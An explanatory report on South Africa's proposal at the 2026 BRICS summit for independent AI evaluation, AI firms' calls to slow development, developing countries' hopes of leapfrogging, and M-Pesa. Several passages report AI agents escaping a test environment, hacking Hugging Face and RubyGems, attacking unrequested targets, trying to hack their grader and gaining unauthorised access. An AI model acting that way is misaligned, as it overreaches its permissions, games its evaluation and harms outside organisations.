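# How South Africa and the Global South weigh warnings about AI against hopes of leapfrogging

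## What did Ramaphosa propose, and what prompted it?

On 13 September 2026 Cyril Ramaphosa, the president of South Africa, asked the BRICS countries to set up an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI). He also asked for investment in the AI capacity of developing economies. He was speaking at the 18th BRICS summit in New Delhi, in a session on inclusive global growth. The day before, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had called for slower progress in AI, and several of his competitors had agreed. Many developing countries want to move faster because they hope AI will let them skip stages of development that richer countries went through. Ramaphosa shares that hope but has also heard the warnings about AI, and he tried to act on both in his proposal.

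BRICS, a forum of large emerging economies, takes its name from Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. *Ramaphosa warns against ‘reckless’ AI approach* (Mzekandaba, 2026) lists Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as later additions. Together, the members represent nearly half of the world's population and over a third of its GDP, according to Ramaphosa in *Intervention by President Cyril Ramaphosa on Multilateralism, Economic-Financial Affairs and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). BRICS is less powerful than its size suggests because it cannot bind its members. Its ministers count "full consultation and consensus" among the group's principles, as SAnews reported in *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance*. Anything Ramaphosa proposes there needs the agreement of every government, and each government then has to carry it out at home.

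BRICS leaders also claim to speak for the Global South, a political grouping of developing and emerging economies in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. Ramaphosa has pressed that claim for years. As BRICS chair, he explained the forum's purpose in *Welcome remarks by BRICS Chair, President Cyril Ramaphosa at the BRICS-Africa Outreach* by recalling the Bandung Conference of 1955, where Asian and African nations demanded a greater voice. In 2025 South Africa also held the presidency of the G20, a club of large economies, and in *Intervention by President Cyril Ramaphosa on Environment, COP30 and Global Health* (2025) he wanted to use it for the "rights and interests of developing economy countries". South Africa's economy is much smaller than China's or India's, so a good part of its influence in BRICS probably comes from speaking for other countries.

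### The speech in New Delhi

In *Statement during session on Shaping the Future for Inclusive Global Growth* (2026), Ramaphosa discussed disaster risk, the energy transition and mining before turning to AI late in the speech. On mining, he wanted countries to process their minerals at home before selling them. His request about AI is based on somewhat similar reasoning, that developing countries should hold part of the industry themselves and depend less on buying from abroad.

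Ramaphosa began the AI passage with the benefits. He told the other leaders that AI could bring "a new era of productivity and human progress" and help to reduce inequality, poverty and underdevelopment, if people used it "effectively and responsibly". He named medicine, education, science and agriculture among the fields that AI could transform, but gave no figures or examples for any of them.

Ramaphosa then turned to the dangers, relying entirely on warnings from the developers of the most powerful systems. He asked the leaders to listen to those developers and repeated their warnings about advanced hacking, help with making biological weapons, systems that act on their own, manipulation, mass surveillance, lost jobs and, last on the list, systems that humans may find hard to control. The list mixes things people might do with AI and things AI might do without anyone intending it. Only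 a handful of companies make frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and none of them is South African, so the country's president has to trust the companies selling these models to tell him how dangerous they are. This is a decent argument for an independent evaluator, though Ramaphosa did not put it that way.

"We should therefore neither fear AI nor approach it recklessly," Ramaphosa said, and he called on leaders to make sure that "human governance advances as rapidly as artificial intelligence itself". He told the summit that South Africa agreed with people in the industry, such as Amodei, who want AI companies to face formal outside checks, audits and "government authority". *SA calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026), from the government's news agency, SAnews, paraphrased the last item as "government oversight", but the official text has "authority",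 as does the quotation of his spoken words in Anadolu Agency's *South Africa's president calls for independent AI oversight mechanism under BRICS* (2026). The difference matters because an authority can forbid what an overseer may only be able to watch. Amodei had argued for the stronger power three months earlier, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported.

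Ramaphosa defended outside checks by pointing to aviation, pharmaceuticals, nuclear power and finance, where such oversight is standard because mistakes can seriously harm the public. The comparison supports the principle of outside checks reasonably well but is less helpful on how to enforce them. BRICS has no laws, whereas an aviation regulator can ground an aircraft because national law gives it that power.

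Ramaphosa made the proposal in a single sentence, asking BRICS to establish the "international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI". Independent evaluation means that people who do not answer to an AI model's maker test the model's abilities and behaviour. Neither SAnews nor Anadolu reported a host, a budget or a starting date, and Ramaphosa did not say whether BRICS scientists would test models themselves or review tests that others had run.

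He did name four supports for the mechanism, and Xinhua's *South Africa calls for inclusive BRICS AI framework* (2026) quoted all of them.

- "Meaningful human-control principles" are presumably rules to ensure that a person can still direct an AI system and stop it. Ramaphosa did not spell them out.
- "Mandatory reporting of serious incidents" would oblige somebody, most naturally the companies, to disclose cases in which a system does harm or gets out of its makers' hands. Mzekandaba added drily that there had been quite a few of these already.
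- "Progressively stronger safeguards as capability increases" would put a very capable model under stricter conditions than a weak one. Companies do some of this of their own accord. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had just delayed its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards and make sure that it met a cybersecurity threshold, as Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported.
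- "Simultaneous investment in sovereign AI capacity for developing economy countries" is the item that nobody in the AI industry had asked for that weekend.

Sovereign AI capacity is a country's ability to run, adapt and oversee AI with computers, data and people under its own control. Much of the expense is compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models. Investment is a little odd as an item on this list, since the other three are restraints. One possible reason for including it is technical. A country without computers and trained people cannot check anybody's model, so it would have to trust the evaluators just as it now trusts the companies. Another possible reason is political. Governments that hope to catch up will not readily agree to safety rules if the rules come first and the money comes later or never, and the word "simultaneous" excludes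 that order. Ramaphosa did not say which reason he had in mind, and the two are compatible.

He also welcomed a proposal by China's president, Xi Jinping, for a BRICS "AI ecosystem", and supported the group's existing scientific projects, including a telescope and data network and a vaccine research centre. The group has therefore attempted joint science before, but the evaluation mechanism would be much more contentious than a telescope project because it would involve checking a rival company's product.

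### The slowdown call

Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September, after several months in which people inside the AI companies had publicly expressed growing worry. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown did not exist, so the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

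AI agents running on OpenAI's models then broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a command line. Mzekandaba identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released. In August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly said the company would pause much of its model development for two weeks to strengthen its defences. In the second week of September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives.

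Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The second was that the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

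That forecast is Amodei's own judgement, but his argument for how to use the extra time is easier to assess. He thinks the pause that people proposed in 2023 made little sense then, because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from such weak models. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thinks an extra year or two of that work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take the time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

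He set out three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Their governments would help, since some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, the democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

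Other AI leaders quickly backed Amodei. Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026) reports that Altman wrote "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" and promised outside evaluators the same kind of access. It also quotes Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic, as writing "Dario is right". Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the details needed refining but the "direction is correct". According to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

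The firmest promise to come out of the weekend was the one from Anthropic and OpenAI about evaluators. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) listed competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and pushback from President Donald Trump as obstacles to anything more. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI*, found that other technology leaders objected to the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case to "stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that an unregulated race was dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all.

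### Oversight and capacity, but no slowdown

The New Delhi speech may have been a reply to the essay, as the headline of allAfrica's *Ramaphosa Urges Caution On AI Advancements, Echoing Developers* (2026) suggests, but the dates fit without settling the matter. Ramaphosa reached India on the Friday, before the essay came out, and he did not mention it in the AI passage. He credited Amodei with the demand for checks, audits and government authority, and Amodei had been making a similar case since June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei complained that policy moves too slowly for AI and likened political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a wise but very slow tree.

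That June complaint is much closer than the September essay to what Ramaphosa told the summit. Ramaphosa asked for governance that advances as fast as AI, whereas Amodei had concluded by September that faster governance would not be enough. SAnews, Anadolu and Xinhua do not report Ramaphosa asking for AI to slow down, and the support for safeguards presupposes that AI will keep becoming more capable.

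Ramaphosa also insisted that AI's capability must "never" move beyond our capacity to understand, supervise and control it. Taken strictly, this commits him to a slowdown whenever supervision falls behind, and Amodei argues that it is falling behind now. Ramaphosa did not draw that conclusion. He may reject it, or a summit devoted to growth may have been the wrong place to announce it. Either way, his position is less settled than the phrase about neither fear nor recklessness suggests.

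The two men also had different partners in mind. Amodei wanted democracies to coordinate first and approach authoritarian governments afterwards. After his essay, his policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for blocking sales of the most advanced chips to "adversarial nations like China". Ramaphosa was addressing a forum whose founding members include China and Russia, and he supported Xi's plan in the same session. Even so, the two men's proposals have some common ground. Amodei thinks countries could agree to test models for cyber and biological dangers before release, perhaps through a global standards body, and Ramaphosa's mechanism could conceivably grow into something similar. Amodei rates such an agreement as harder to achieve than a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, but easier than a speed limit on self-improving AI.

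Amodei's three steps seem to have no overlap with Ramaphosa's proposal on capacity. They concern the companies that build frontier models and the governments that might restrain them, so a country with no such company has no part in them. Palihapitiya's complaint about open source, whatever his motives, concerns something that matters to such a country. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable computers, are the most obvious starting point for a government that wants AI under its own control and cannot afford to train a model from scratch. Li Xiuquan, a Chinese research official whom Mzekandaba quotes, made much the same pitch to developing countries at a conference in Shanghai, saying that open-source technology and shared data would put AI within their reach.

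The day after the speech, The Irish Times published *AI might kill us all but we want it* (2026), a headline that captures the other side of the argument well. According to the summary beneath it, developing countries hope that AI will let them "leapfrog entire stages of technology development". Leapfrogging means adopting a newer technology without first building the older one that richer countries went through. A headline is weak evidence of what dozens of governments want, and the declaration that BRICS leaders adopted in New Delhi is a better guide. But Ramaphosa plainly finds the idea attractive too. In November he led a South African delegation to Silicon Valley, where he made the case for investment and partnership and told the audience that his country and his continent "should not be left behind" (*South African AI opportunity conference*, 2026).

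## What do other developing countries want from AI?

Developing countries mostly want more AI, at a price they can afford, and a say in the rules. BRICS and other groups that include developing countries adopted several texts on AI in 2025 and 2026, which repeat these requests. Governments usually listed safety as one aim among several. Requests for AI companies to slow down are much harder to find.

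### What the BRICS leaders agreed

BRICS leaders adopted the New Delhi Declaration at their September summit. According to *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* (MK, 2026), a column in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer, the leaders called for access, safety, security and international cooperation on AI, particularly for the Global South, and promised digital skills and a workforce ready for the future. They recognised that AI carries risks but proposed no restraint on the development of frontier models.

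The promise on skills is the easiest for members to keep, because each government can train people in its own schools. Access depends on whoever owns the models and chips, which for most BRICS members means foreign companies. The safety of a frontier model depends even more on its maker. So when most of these governments sign a statement about safe and accessible AI, they are hoping that others will provide it.

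MK does not list independent evaluation among the promises, and the dates make it unlikely that the leaders took up Ramaphosa's version of it. The text in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026* (2026) is dated 12 September, and he made his proposal on the 13th. Hindustan Times' *Terror, tariffs and AI* (2026) listed the declaration's main points at 8.23 that morning, about seven hours before SAnews reported his speech. Officials normally negotiate such a text long before the leaders arrive. South Africa could have raised the idea earlier, since India's year as chair included more than four hundred BRICS meetings in thirty cities, but Ramaphosa's wording on the day ("accordingly proposes") reads more like a new idea than a report on one his officials had been negotiating.

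The BRICS leaders had already issued a separate statement on AI in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, when Brazil held the chair. They called AI a "milestone opportunity" for development and set conditions for governing it. They said global governance should reduce the risks and meet the needs of all countries, especially those of the Global South. It must also work within national regulations and the UN Charter, and respect sovereignty. D'Auria, who summarised the statement for the Brazilian presidency, writes that all countries have the right to benefit from, develop and use AI, whatever their stage of economic development.

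A right to develop AI is harder to satisfy than a right to benefit from it, which a company could meet by selling cheap subscriptions. A right to develop AI could conflict with a slowdown that limited who may train powerful models or buy the best chips. The condition about sovereignty also creates a difficulty for Ramaphosa. If global governance has to operate under national rules, outside evaluators can go only where a national government lets them. China could accept evaluation in principle and still choose which Chinese models the evaluators see.

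The main requests changed little over the following year. BRICS foreign ministers met in New Delhi on 14 and 15 May 2026 and committed the members to carrying out their joint statement on AI governance (NDTV, 2026). They also saw major opportunities for growth in AI and wanted cooperation to make AI resources more accessible, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* (2026). They issued the result as a *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document* (2026), a form diplomats usually use when they cannot agree on a joint statement. AI is unlikely to have caused any disagreement, because the wording on it changed so little.

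The consensus rule probably explains much of this, since governments can most safely agree on wording they have all accepted before. But the rule also makes BRICS slow to react. The attack on Hugging Face came between the Rio and New Delhi summits, yet in New Delhi the leaders asked for roughly what they had asked for in 2025.

### China's offer

Xi Jinping was more specific in *Full text of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech at Session II* (Xi, 2026), where he presented five initiatives and put AI first. China would take the lead in setting up an open-source AI community for BRICS, in which members would presumably share models and code. China would also support joint work on large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and hold seminars and training courses.

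The other four initiatives concern trade, digital industry, manufacturing and engineers, and most of them also relate to AI. China would push for a BRICS cloud platform, help other members build smart factories and work with them on standards for these. It also proposed an alliance to train engineers, whose qualifications every member would recognise.

Xi gave no budget for any of this and did not promise chips. The cloud platform comes closest to an offer of compute, but he did not say who would own the machines or where they would be. Those details matter a great deal to a country that wants sovereign AI capacity. A health ministry that downloads a Chinese open-weight model and runs it on its own computers can keep using it whatever happens in Beijing. If the ministry runs the model on a cloud that a Chinese company controls, it has only replaced one foreign supplier with another. Xi's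 offer therefore covers a good part of what Ramaphosa asked for, including the models and the training, but leaves open the most expensive part, which is compute.

Xi presented all this as sharing the opportunities of China's development. He did not discuss what China would get in return, but some of it is easy to guess. Programmers who learn on Chinese models will probably keep building with them, and the models' makers can use any improvements they publish. Factories built to standards that China helped write are likely to buy Chinese equipment. China would also gain diplomatically, because Xi used the same speech to ask for faster work on a "consensus-based global AI governance framework", and China will need other countries' votes to shape it.

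Countries that accept the offer could still benefit from it. China's self-interest is a reason to expect it to deliver, perhaps a better one than generosity. Xi pointed to a record of more than 2,000 development projects in five years and training for over 200,000 professionals. But these are China's own figures, and they cover development in general, so they are a weak guide to how much AI help would arrive.

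Ramaphosa welcomed China's plan for AI in BRICS, but nothing in the two reports cited here commits South Africa to Chinese models or a Chinese cloud. The headline of Patel (2026), *Ramaphosa Backs China's Brics AI plan, warns against risks*, says he backs the plan. The text of Channel Africa's *SA President backs China's proposal for BRICS AI ecosystem* is a little more cautious. It reports that South Africa supports China's proposal to develop an AI ecosystem for BRICS, and that Ramaphosa stressed cooperative, safe and inclusive frameworks. Its direct quotations from him are about his own proposal, not China's, and include an aside that "there have been serious incidents already".

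His two positions are partly compatible. Open-weight models are easier to evaluate than closed ones, since a tester with suitable computers does not need the maker's permission. But if testers find something dangerous, nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. The stronger safeguards that Ramaphosa demands as models become more capable would have to apply before a developer publishes a model, and a community devoted to open source may not like that. Xi did not address this problem in his speech.

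### India puts adoption first

India had set out its own position in February 2026, when it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, a far larger meeting than BRICS. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) reports that 86 countries and two international organisations backed the final text. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined soon afterwards, bringing the total to 91 signatories, according to TV BRICS's *Representatives of 91 countries and international organisations sign AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026).

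Trustworthy AI is one of seven "chakras", or pillars, in the participants' declaration, according to CADE Project's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026). The others are skills, access for social empowerment, energy efficiency, AI for science, the "democratising" of AI resources, and economic growth and social good. Business Today quotes a passage on affordability, in which the countries call access to AI resources critical if all of them are to "develop, adopt and deploy AI". As in Rio, the countries aim to develop AI as well as use it.

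Even the pillar on energy is partly about access. In the official text, which India's Ministry of External Affairs published, the participants recognise AI's growing demands on energy, infrastructure and natural resources, and add that affordable systems may widen access and speed up local innovation. Poorer countries have a better chance of running a model themselves if it needs fewer chips and less electricity.

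The declaration's principles are voluntary and its wording is weak, so its 91 endorsements do not amount to a mandate. On retraining workers, for example, participants "take note of" a set of voluntary principles and a playbook, a phrase diplomats tend to use for documents they do not want to be held to. So many governments could sign partly because signing committed them to so little. The declaration is decent evidence of which ideas about AI they like, but weaker evidence of which ones they will fund.

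Indian analysts similarly prioritized adoption after the AI companies called for a slowdown. CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) reported their view that spreading the technology and managing its consequences is a more immediate concern for India because the country is not yet pushing the AI frontier. They have a point, since India's government can decide how hospitals and schools use AI but cannot slow down a frontier model that an American company is training.

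Still, a government can treat adoption as "more immediate" and also want others to build AI more slowly. India's distance from the frontier would make the pace of development there irrelevant only if frontier AI didn't affect India, and the analysts themselves expect consequences that India will have to manage.

### Did BRICS miss the warning?

MK thinks so. In the column, MK argues that the leaders discussed how societies could adopt AI while the companies building the most powerful systems were warning that AI development itself had become reckless. MK bases this case on events that had already happened, not on predictions of human extinction, and accepts that no government should make policy from one researcher's worst case. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three in which its models had gained unauthorised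 access to real organisations. OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software code, two months before they reached Hugging Face.

Three cases in 141,006 is about one in 47,000, but companies now give AI agents so many tasks that even this low rate could mean many failures. The rate in ordinary use could be lower or higher than in tests, and the review does not establish which. But MK needs the review to show only that failures of this kind had happened more than once and at more than one company.

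MK wants India to propose a pause that outsiders can verify. Frontier companies would accept independent evaluators inside their organisations, with access to training systems and incident reports. Governments would agree in advance on the levels of capability that trigger more testing or a temporary halt. MK worries that a pause might hurt countries like India by preserving the lead of American and Chinese companies, and so wants India to ask for wider access, computing in the public interest and systems in local languages as part of the same bargain. The proposal resembles Ramaphosa's pairing of evaluation with investment, but Ramaphosa did not ask for a pause.

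"BRICS missed the warning" is too strong as a description of the whole summit. The declaration has the same date as Amodei's essay, so the leaders could hardly have answered him in it. Ramaphosa passed on the warnings at length the next day, in a speech that MK does not mention. Most BRICS members also have no frontier AI company to restrain, so a promise by Ethiopia or Egypt to slow down would not slow AI development.

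This reply is convincing about the essay but much less so about the events of the summer. The Hugging Face attack was public by July, as was the statement in which more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for the means to slow down. Officials had weeks to add a sentence to the declaration. A country also doesn't need its own AI company to ask for restraint. Small island states emit very little carbon dioxide, but they have demanded cuts from large emitters for decades because they expect to suffer the damage. BRICS leaders could have made a similar demand about AI. MK's criticism seems right, at least about the declaration.

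### A say in the rules

Developing countries were more outspoken at the United Nations in New York in late September. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report, describes growing concern about AI among leaders from Africa, Asia and Latin America after the safety breaches and the researchers' warnings. Altman and Amodei attended a Security Council session on AI and urged governments to cooperate.

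Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the session that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users" of technology that others design. She also objected that they receive standards they had too small a part in writing. A seat on a standards committee would address the second complaint fairly easily, but Congo would remain a user of other people's models until it had its own computers and engineers.

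Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, chaired the debate. He said that 128 delegations had raised AI at the UN this year, compared with five delegations four years earlier. He wanted governments to ask who designs the technology, who benefits, who bears the risks and who answers for the harm. The last two questions make safety a matter of fairness, and countries that build no AI have as much reason to ask them as countries that do. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, compared the debate to the one on climate change and said developing nations should have an equal voice in both. President Trump dismissed the concerns about AI as a "hoax".

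The same report gives two estimates of how much poorer countries could gain from AI, and they are hard to reconcile. The World Bank has said that AI could bring developing countries a century's worth of development within a decade, if they fix their gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. The International Monetary Fund expects AI to add about 4% to the economy of sub-Saharan Africa over the next decade, under the right conditions. Many fast-growing economies add more than that in a single year. A finance minister who believes the World Bank's estimate has far more reason to avoid delay than one who believes the IMF's.

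Some civil-society groups think governments are asking for the wrong thing. The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance made this case in APC's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), addressed on 3 July to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They write that a handful of American and Chinese corporations control over 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity. People in the South, they add, do badly paid work to train the models and supply the minerals, land, energy and water, but have no power to shape the industry or share in its gains. If that is the problem, cheaper access to the same companies' products will not solve it and may make countries more dependent.

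The groups want an end to "AI extractivism", their term for this taking of labour and resources from the South, as well as action against corporate impunity and a framework for governing data that treats countries fairly. Their two other demands would change more in practice. One is investment in global public compute, which would presumably give countries access to computers that no technology company owns. This would partly fill the gap in Xi's offer, though somebody would have to pay for it.

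The remaining demand is based on a principle from climate agreements, "common but differentiated responsibilities", which holds that every country has duties but those that did most to cause a problem and have the most money to fix it carry more of the burden. The groups apply it to international cooperation on AI. If it were extended to a slowdown, the leading companies in the United States and China would presumably hold back while poorer countries continued to catch up. That is about as close as anyone comes to heeding the warnings while keeping the hopes of leapfrogging. The climate precedent is not altogether encouraging, since governments have argued for more than thirty years about who owes what under this principle.

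These groups have no electorate, and their view of AI as neocolonial may not be widely shared in the Global South. But they are more consistent than the governments in that they object to Chinese dominance as well as American. Their argument therefore counts against the open-source offer that Ramaphosa welcomed, at least where the AI would run on Chinese machines.

### What became of South Africa's proposal

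Xinhua, China's state news agency, and Channel Africa both covered Ramaphosa's proposal for an evaluation mechanism on the day he made it, and neither reported a response from any other government. Same-day reports are weak evidence, though, and Xinhua's coverage suggests that Beijing did not find the proposal embarrassing. Xi did not mention evaluation in his own speech, but Ramaphosa was responding to Xi's plan, so Xi may well have spoken first and his silence should not count as a refusal.

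A better indication came six weeks later, on 27 October, when representatives of the parliaments of ten BRICS countries, including South Africa, met in New Delhi and issued a joint statement. IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026) quotes it at some length. In the passage on AI, the representatives described AI as an "immense opportunity" for growth and asked for fairer access to AI resources, capacity building, energy-efficient systems and stronger "digital sovereignty". They also wanted AI to be safe and reliable, and to reduce its potential risks, but they did not mention independent evaluation or incident reporting in that passage.

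The parliaments' omission of the idea shows that South Africa's president had not yet brought it into common use, even in a text that his own country's legislators helped to issue. Governments may not have dropped it, since parliaments do not conduct foreign policy. The investment half of his proposal has done better, though mostly because BRICS was already asking for capacity building before he spoke.

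The scientists may be more receptive. A statement for a forum of the BRICS science academies, published by the Indian National Science Academy (INSA, 2026), called for "responsible and trusted AI development" and the protection of sovereign interests. Academies are an obvious place to look for independent evaluators, but the statement is mainly about using AI for development and resilience, which is quite different from testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

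China takes over the BRICS chair in 2027, as NDTV noted. The chair has a large say in the agenda, so the mechanism's prospects now depend heavily on China, which has the most advanced AI companies in the group and whose models the evaluators would have most reason to test. China has also proposed an international AI organisation, and the UN already has a scientific panel on AI, so Ramaphosa will have to explain why BRICS needs another body. His support for Xi's open-source plan may at least get his proposal considered.

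## What is leapfrogging, and when has it worked?

Governments that ask for cheap access to AI are mostly hoping to leapfrog, and economists were studying the advantages of arriving late long before AI. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron gave the classic account in an essay of the early 1950s on how Europe industrialised. Karl Marx had held that the most industrial country shows the others their own future. Gerschenkron (1962), in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, called this a half-truth, because a country that starts late may develop quite differently as a result.

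Countries that industrialised late could borrow technology that others had already invented. Fishlow (2003), reviewing *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, explains that they also found substitutes for things England had from the beginning. England could largely leave industrialisation to the market. Germany was short of capital, so large banks supplied it. In Russia, which was further behind, the state took over much of the job. The latecomers that succeeded then grew in a rapid spurt.

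This is less encouraging for countries hoping to leapfrog than it sounds. Gerschenkron's latecomers skipped some institutions, but they still built the factories, and the later they started, the larger their plants tended to be. Their governments paid for this by holding down consumption, sometimes brutally. Fishlow also objects that Gerschenkron focused much more on successes than on failures. Because Gerschenkron's theory draws mainly on countries that caught up, it is a poor guide to how likely a country is to do so.

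In *Technology and Economic Development* (2026), Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson built Gerschenkron's advantage of lateness into a mathematical model. In the model, firms in a country behind the technological frontier can copy, which is faster than inventing. The further behind a country is, the more it has to copy and the faster it grows. In the long run, every country grows as fast as the leaders but stays behind them, at a distance determined by its schools, management, institutions and access to credit.

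In *Catching up in technology*, Perez and Soete (1988) added an argument about timing. While a technology is young, even the leading firms have little experience of it, and entering the industry takes relatively little capital. A latecomer with enough scientific knowledge and decent infrastructure can enter through this "window of opportunity". Later the leaders pull ahead on experience and scale, and entry becomes expensive, even though the technology is by then easy to buy. Perez repeated the point in a 1999 paper for UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, under the heading "Mature technologies are not enough for catching up".

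Leapfrogging therefore seems most likely to work under four conditions.

- The country has little money sunk in the old system. A mill owner who has already paid for a dam and a water wheel has less reason to buy a steam engine than a newcomer has.
- Entry is cheap, either for the people who will use the technology or for the firms that will make it.
- People can learn the skills quickly. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research in which a lack of knowledge held back farmers' use of high-yielding seeds until they learned from experience and from their neighbours.
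- The complementary systems are already in place, as roads have to be before cars are much use.

### Mobile phones and M-Pesa in Kenya

Mobile phones meet these conditions unusually well. A landline network needs a wire to every home, and most poor countries had laid very few, so they had little old investment to protect. A single mast serves a whole district, handsets became cheap, and people needed little training to make calls. Suri and Jack (2016), in *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*, rank the mobile phone among the most quickly and widely adopted technologies in history.

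Once Kenyans had phones, they could use them for payments. M-Pesa, a mobile-money service that the phone company Safaricom launched in March 2007, lets a customer hand cash to a local agent, who credits it to the customer's phone. The customer can then send the money by text message to someone else, who collects cash from another agent. Kenya had only 2,700 cash machines, but M-Pesa built a network of 110,000 agents. Within a decade, at least one person in 96% of Kenyan households was using it.

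Suri and Jack wanted to know whether all this had made anyone less poor. Comparing users with non-users would not have answered the question, since people who sign up for a payment service may be better off to begin with. They compared households by how many new agents had opened nearby. In simplified form, they estimated

y = a + bΔA + controls,

where y is an outcome in 2014, such as whether a household lived in extreme poverty, and ΔA is the change between 2008 and 2010 in the number of agents within a kilometre. The number b is then the effect of one more agent. The controls cover the age and gender of the head of the household and anything common to its local area. For b to measure cause and effect, agents must not have opened mainly in places that were going to prosper anyway. Suri and Jack checked this against earlier data and found no sign of it up to 2010. They ignored later openings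 because companies may have chosen those sites more strategically.

Each additional agent lowered a household's chance of living on less than $1.25 a day by about 0.7 percentage points, or by 1.5 points if a woman headed the household. Suri and Jack estimated that mobile money had lifted at least 194,000 households, 2% of the country's total, out of extreme poverty, and that 185,000 women had moved into business or retail as their main occupation. They calculated these totals by multiplying the estimated effect by the average growth in agents.

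The study has some weaknesses. Outside Nairobi, 35% of the original households had dropped out by 2014, and Suri and Jack left the capital out altogether after 2011. They got similar results in villages that had lost fewer households, which is fairly reassuring. Their results for growth in consumption since 2008 are more troubling than those for its level in 2014. Households headed by women still gained from having more agents nearby, but those headed by men did not, and may even have lost a little. Even for the women, the main benefit was protection against falling consumption.

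Suri and Jack nonetheless ended their paper by writing that mobile money "causes" economic development. *A close look at the long-term impacts of mobile money study* praised the research but argued that this sentence went too far. Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere contested the findings themselves in *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?* Their summary, *The curious case of M-Pesa's miraculous poverty reduction powers* (2019), complains that development agencies, investors and many economists accepted the poverty claim uncritically, much as an earlier generation had accepted microcredit. One reason for caution is that a woman who opens a shop may take customers from the shop next door, and a survey that compares households by their distance from agents is not well suited to detecting such losses.

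M-Pesa probably made some Kenyan families less poor, especially those headed by women. But even if the estimate is exactly right, it lifted only 2% of households out of extreme poverty. Kenya also didn't skip banks permanently. Having more M-Pesa agents nearby made households more likely to open a bank account, perhaps because banks began to compete with M-Pesa or to offer accounts through it. Kenyans got mobile payments before banking, so M-Pesa changed the order of development as much as it let them skip part of it.

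### Why M-Pesa failed in South Africa

South Africa had mobile money before Kenya did, but few South Africans used M-Pesa. The phone company Vodacom launched the service there in 2010 and aimed for 10 million users. Only 76,000 people were actively using it in 2015, according to Fin24's *Vodacom to shut down M-Pesa business* (2016), and Vodacom closed it on 30 June 2016. Customers had plenty of places to use it. ITWeb's *Vodacom abandons M-Pesa in South Africa* (2016) reported more than 15,000 outlets. That is about one outlet for every five active users.

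According to the South African news site TechCentral, Vodacom's chief executive, Shameel Joosub, said M-Pesa needed a critical mass of users and had little prospect of reaching it in a country with "high levels of financial inclusion". A payment service is of little use until the people you want to pay have joined, and South Africans with bank accounts had little reason to join early. The company also blamed weak economic growth, according to The Standard's *Vodacom discontinues M-Pesa services in South Africa*.

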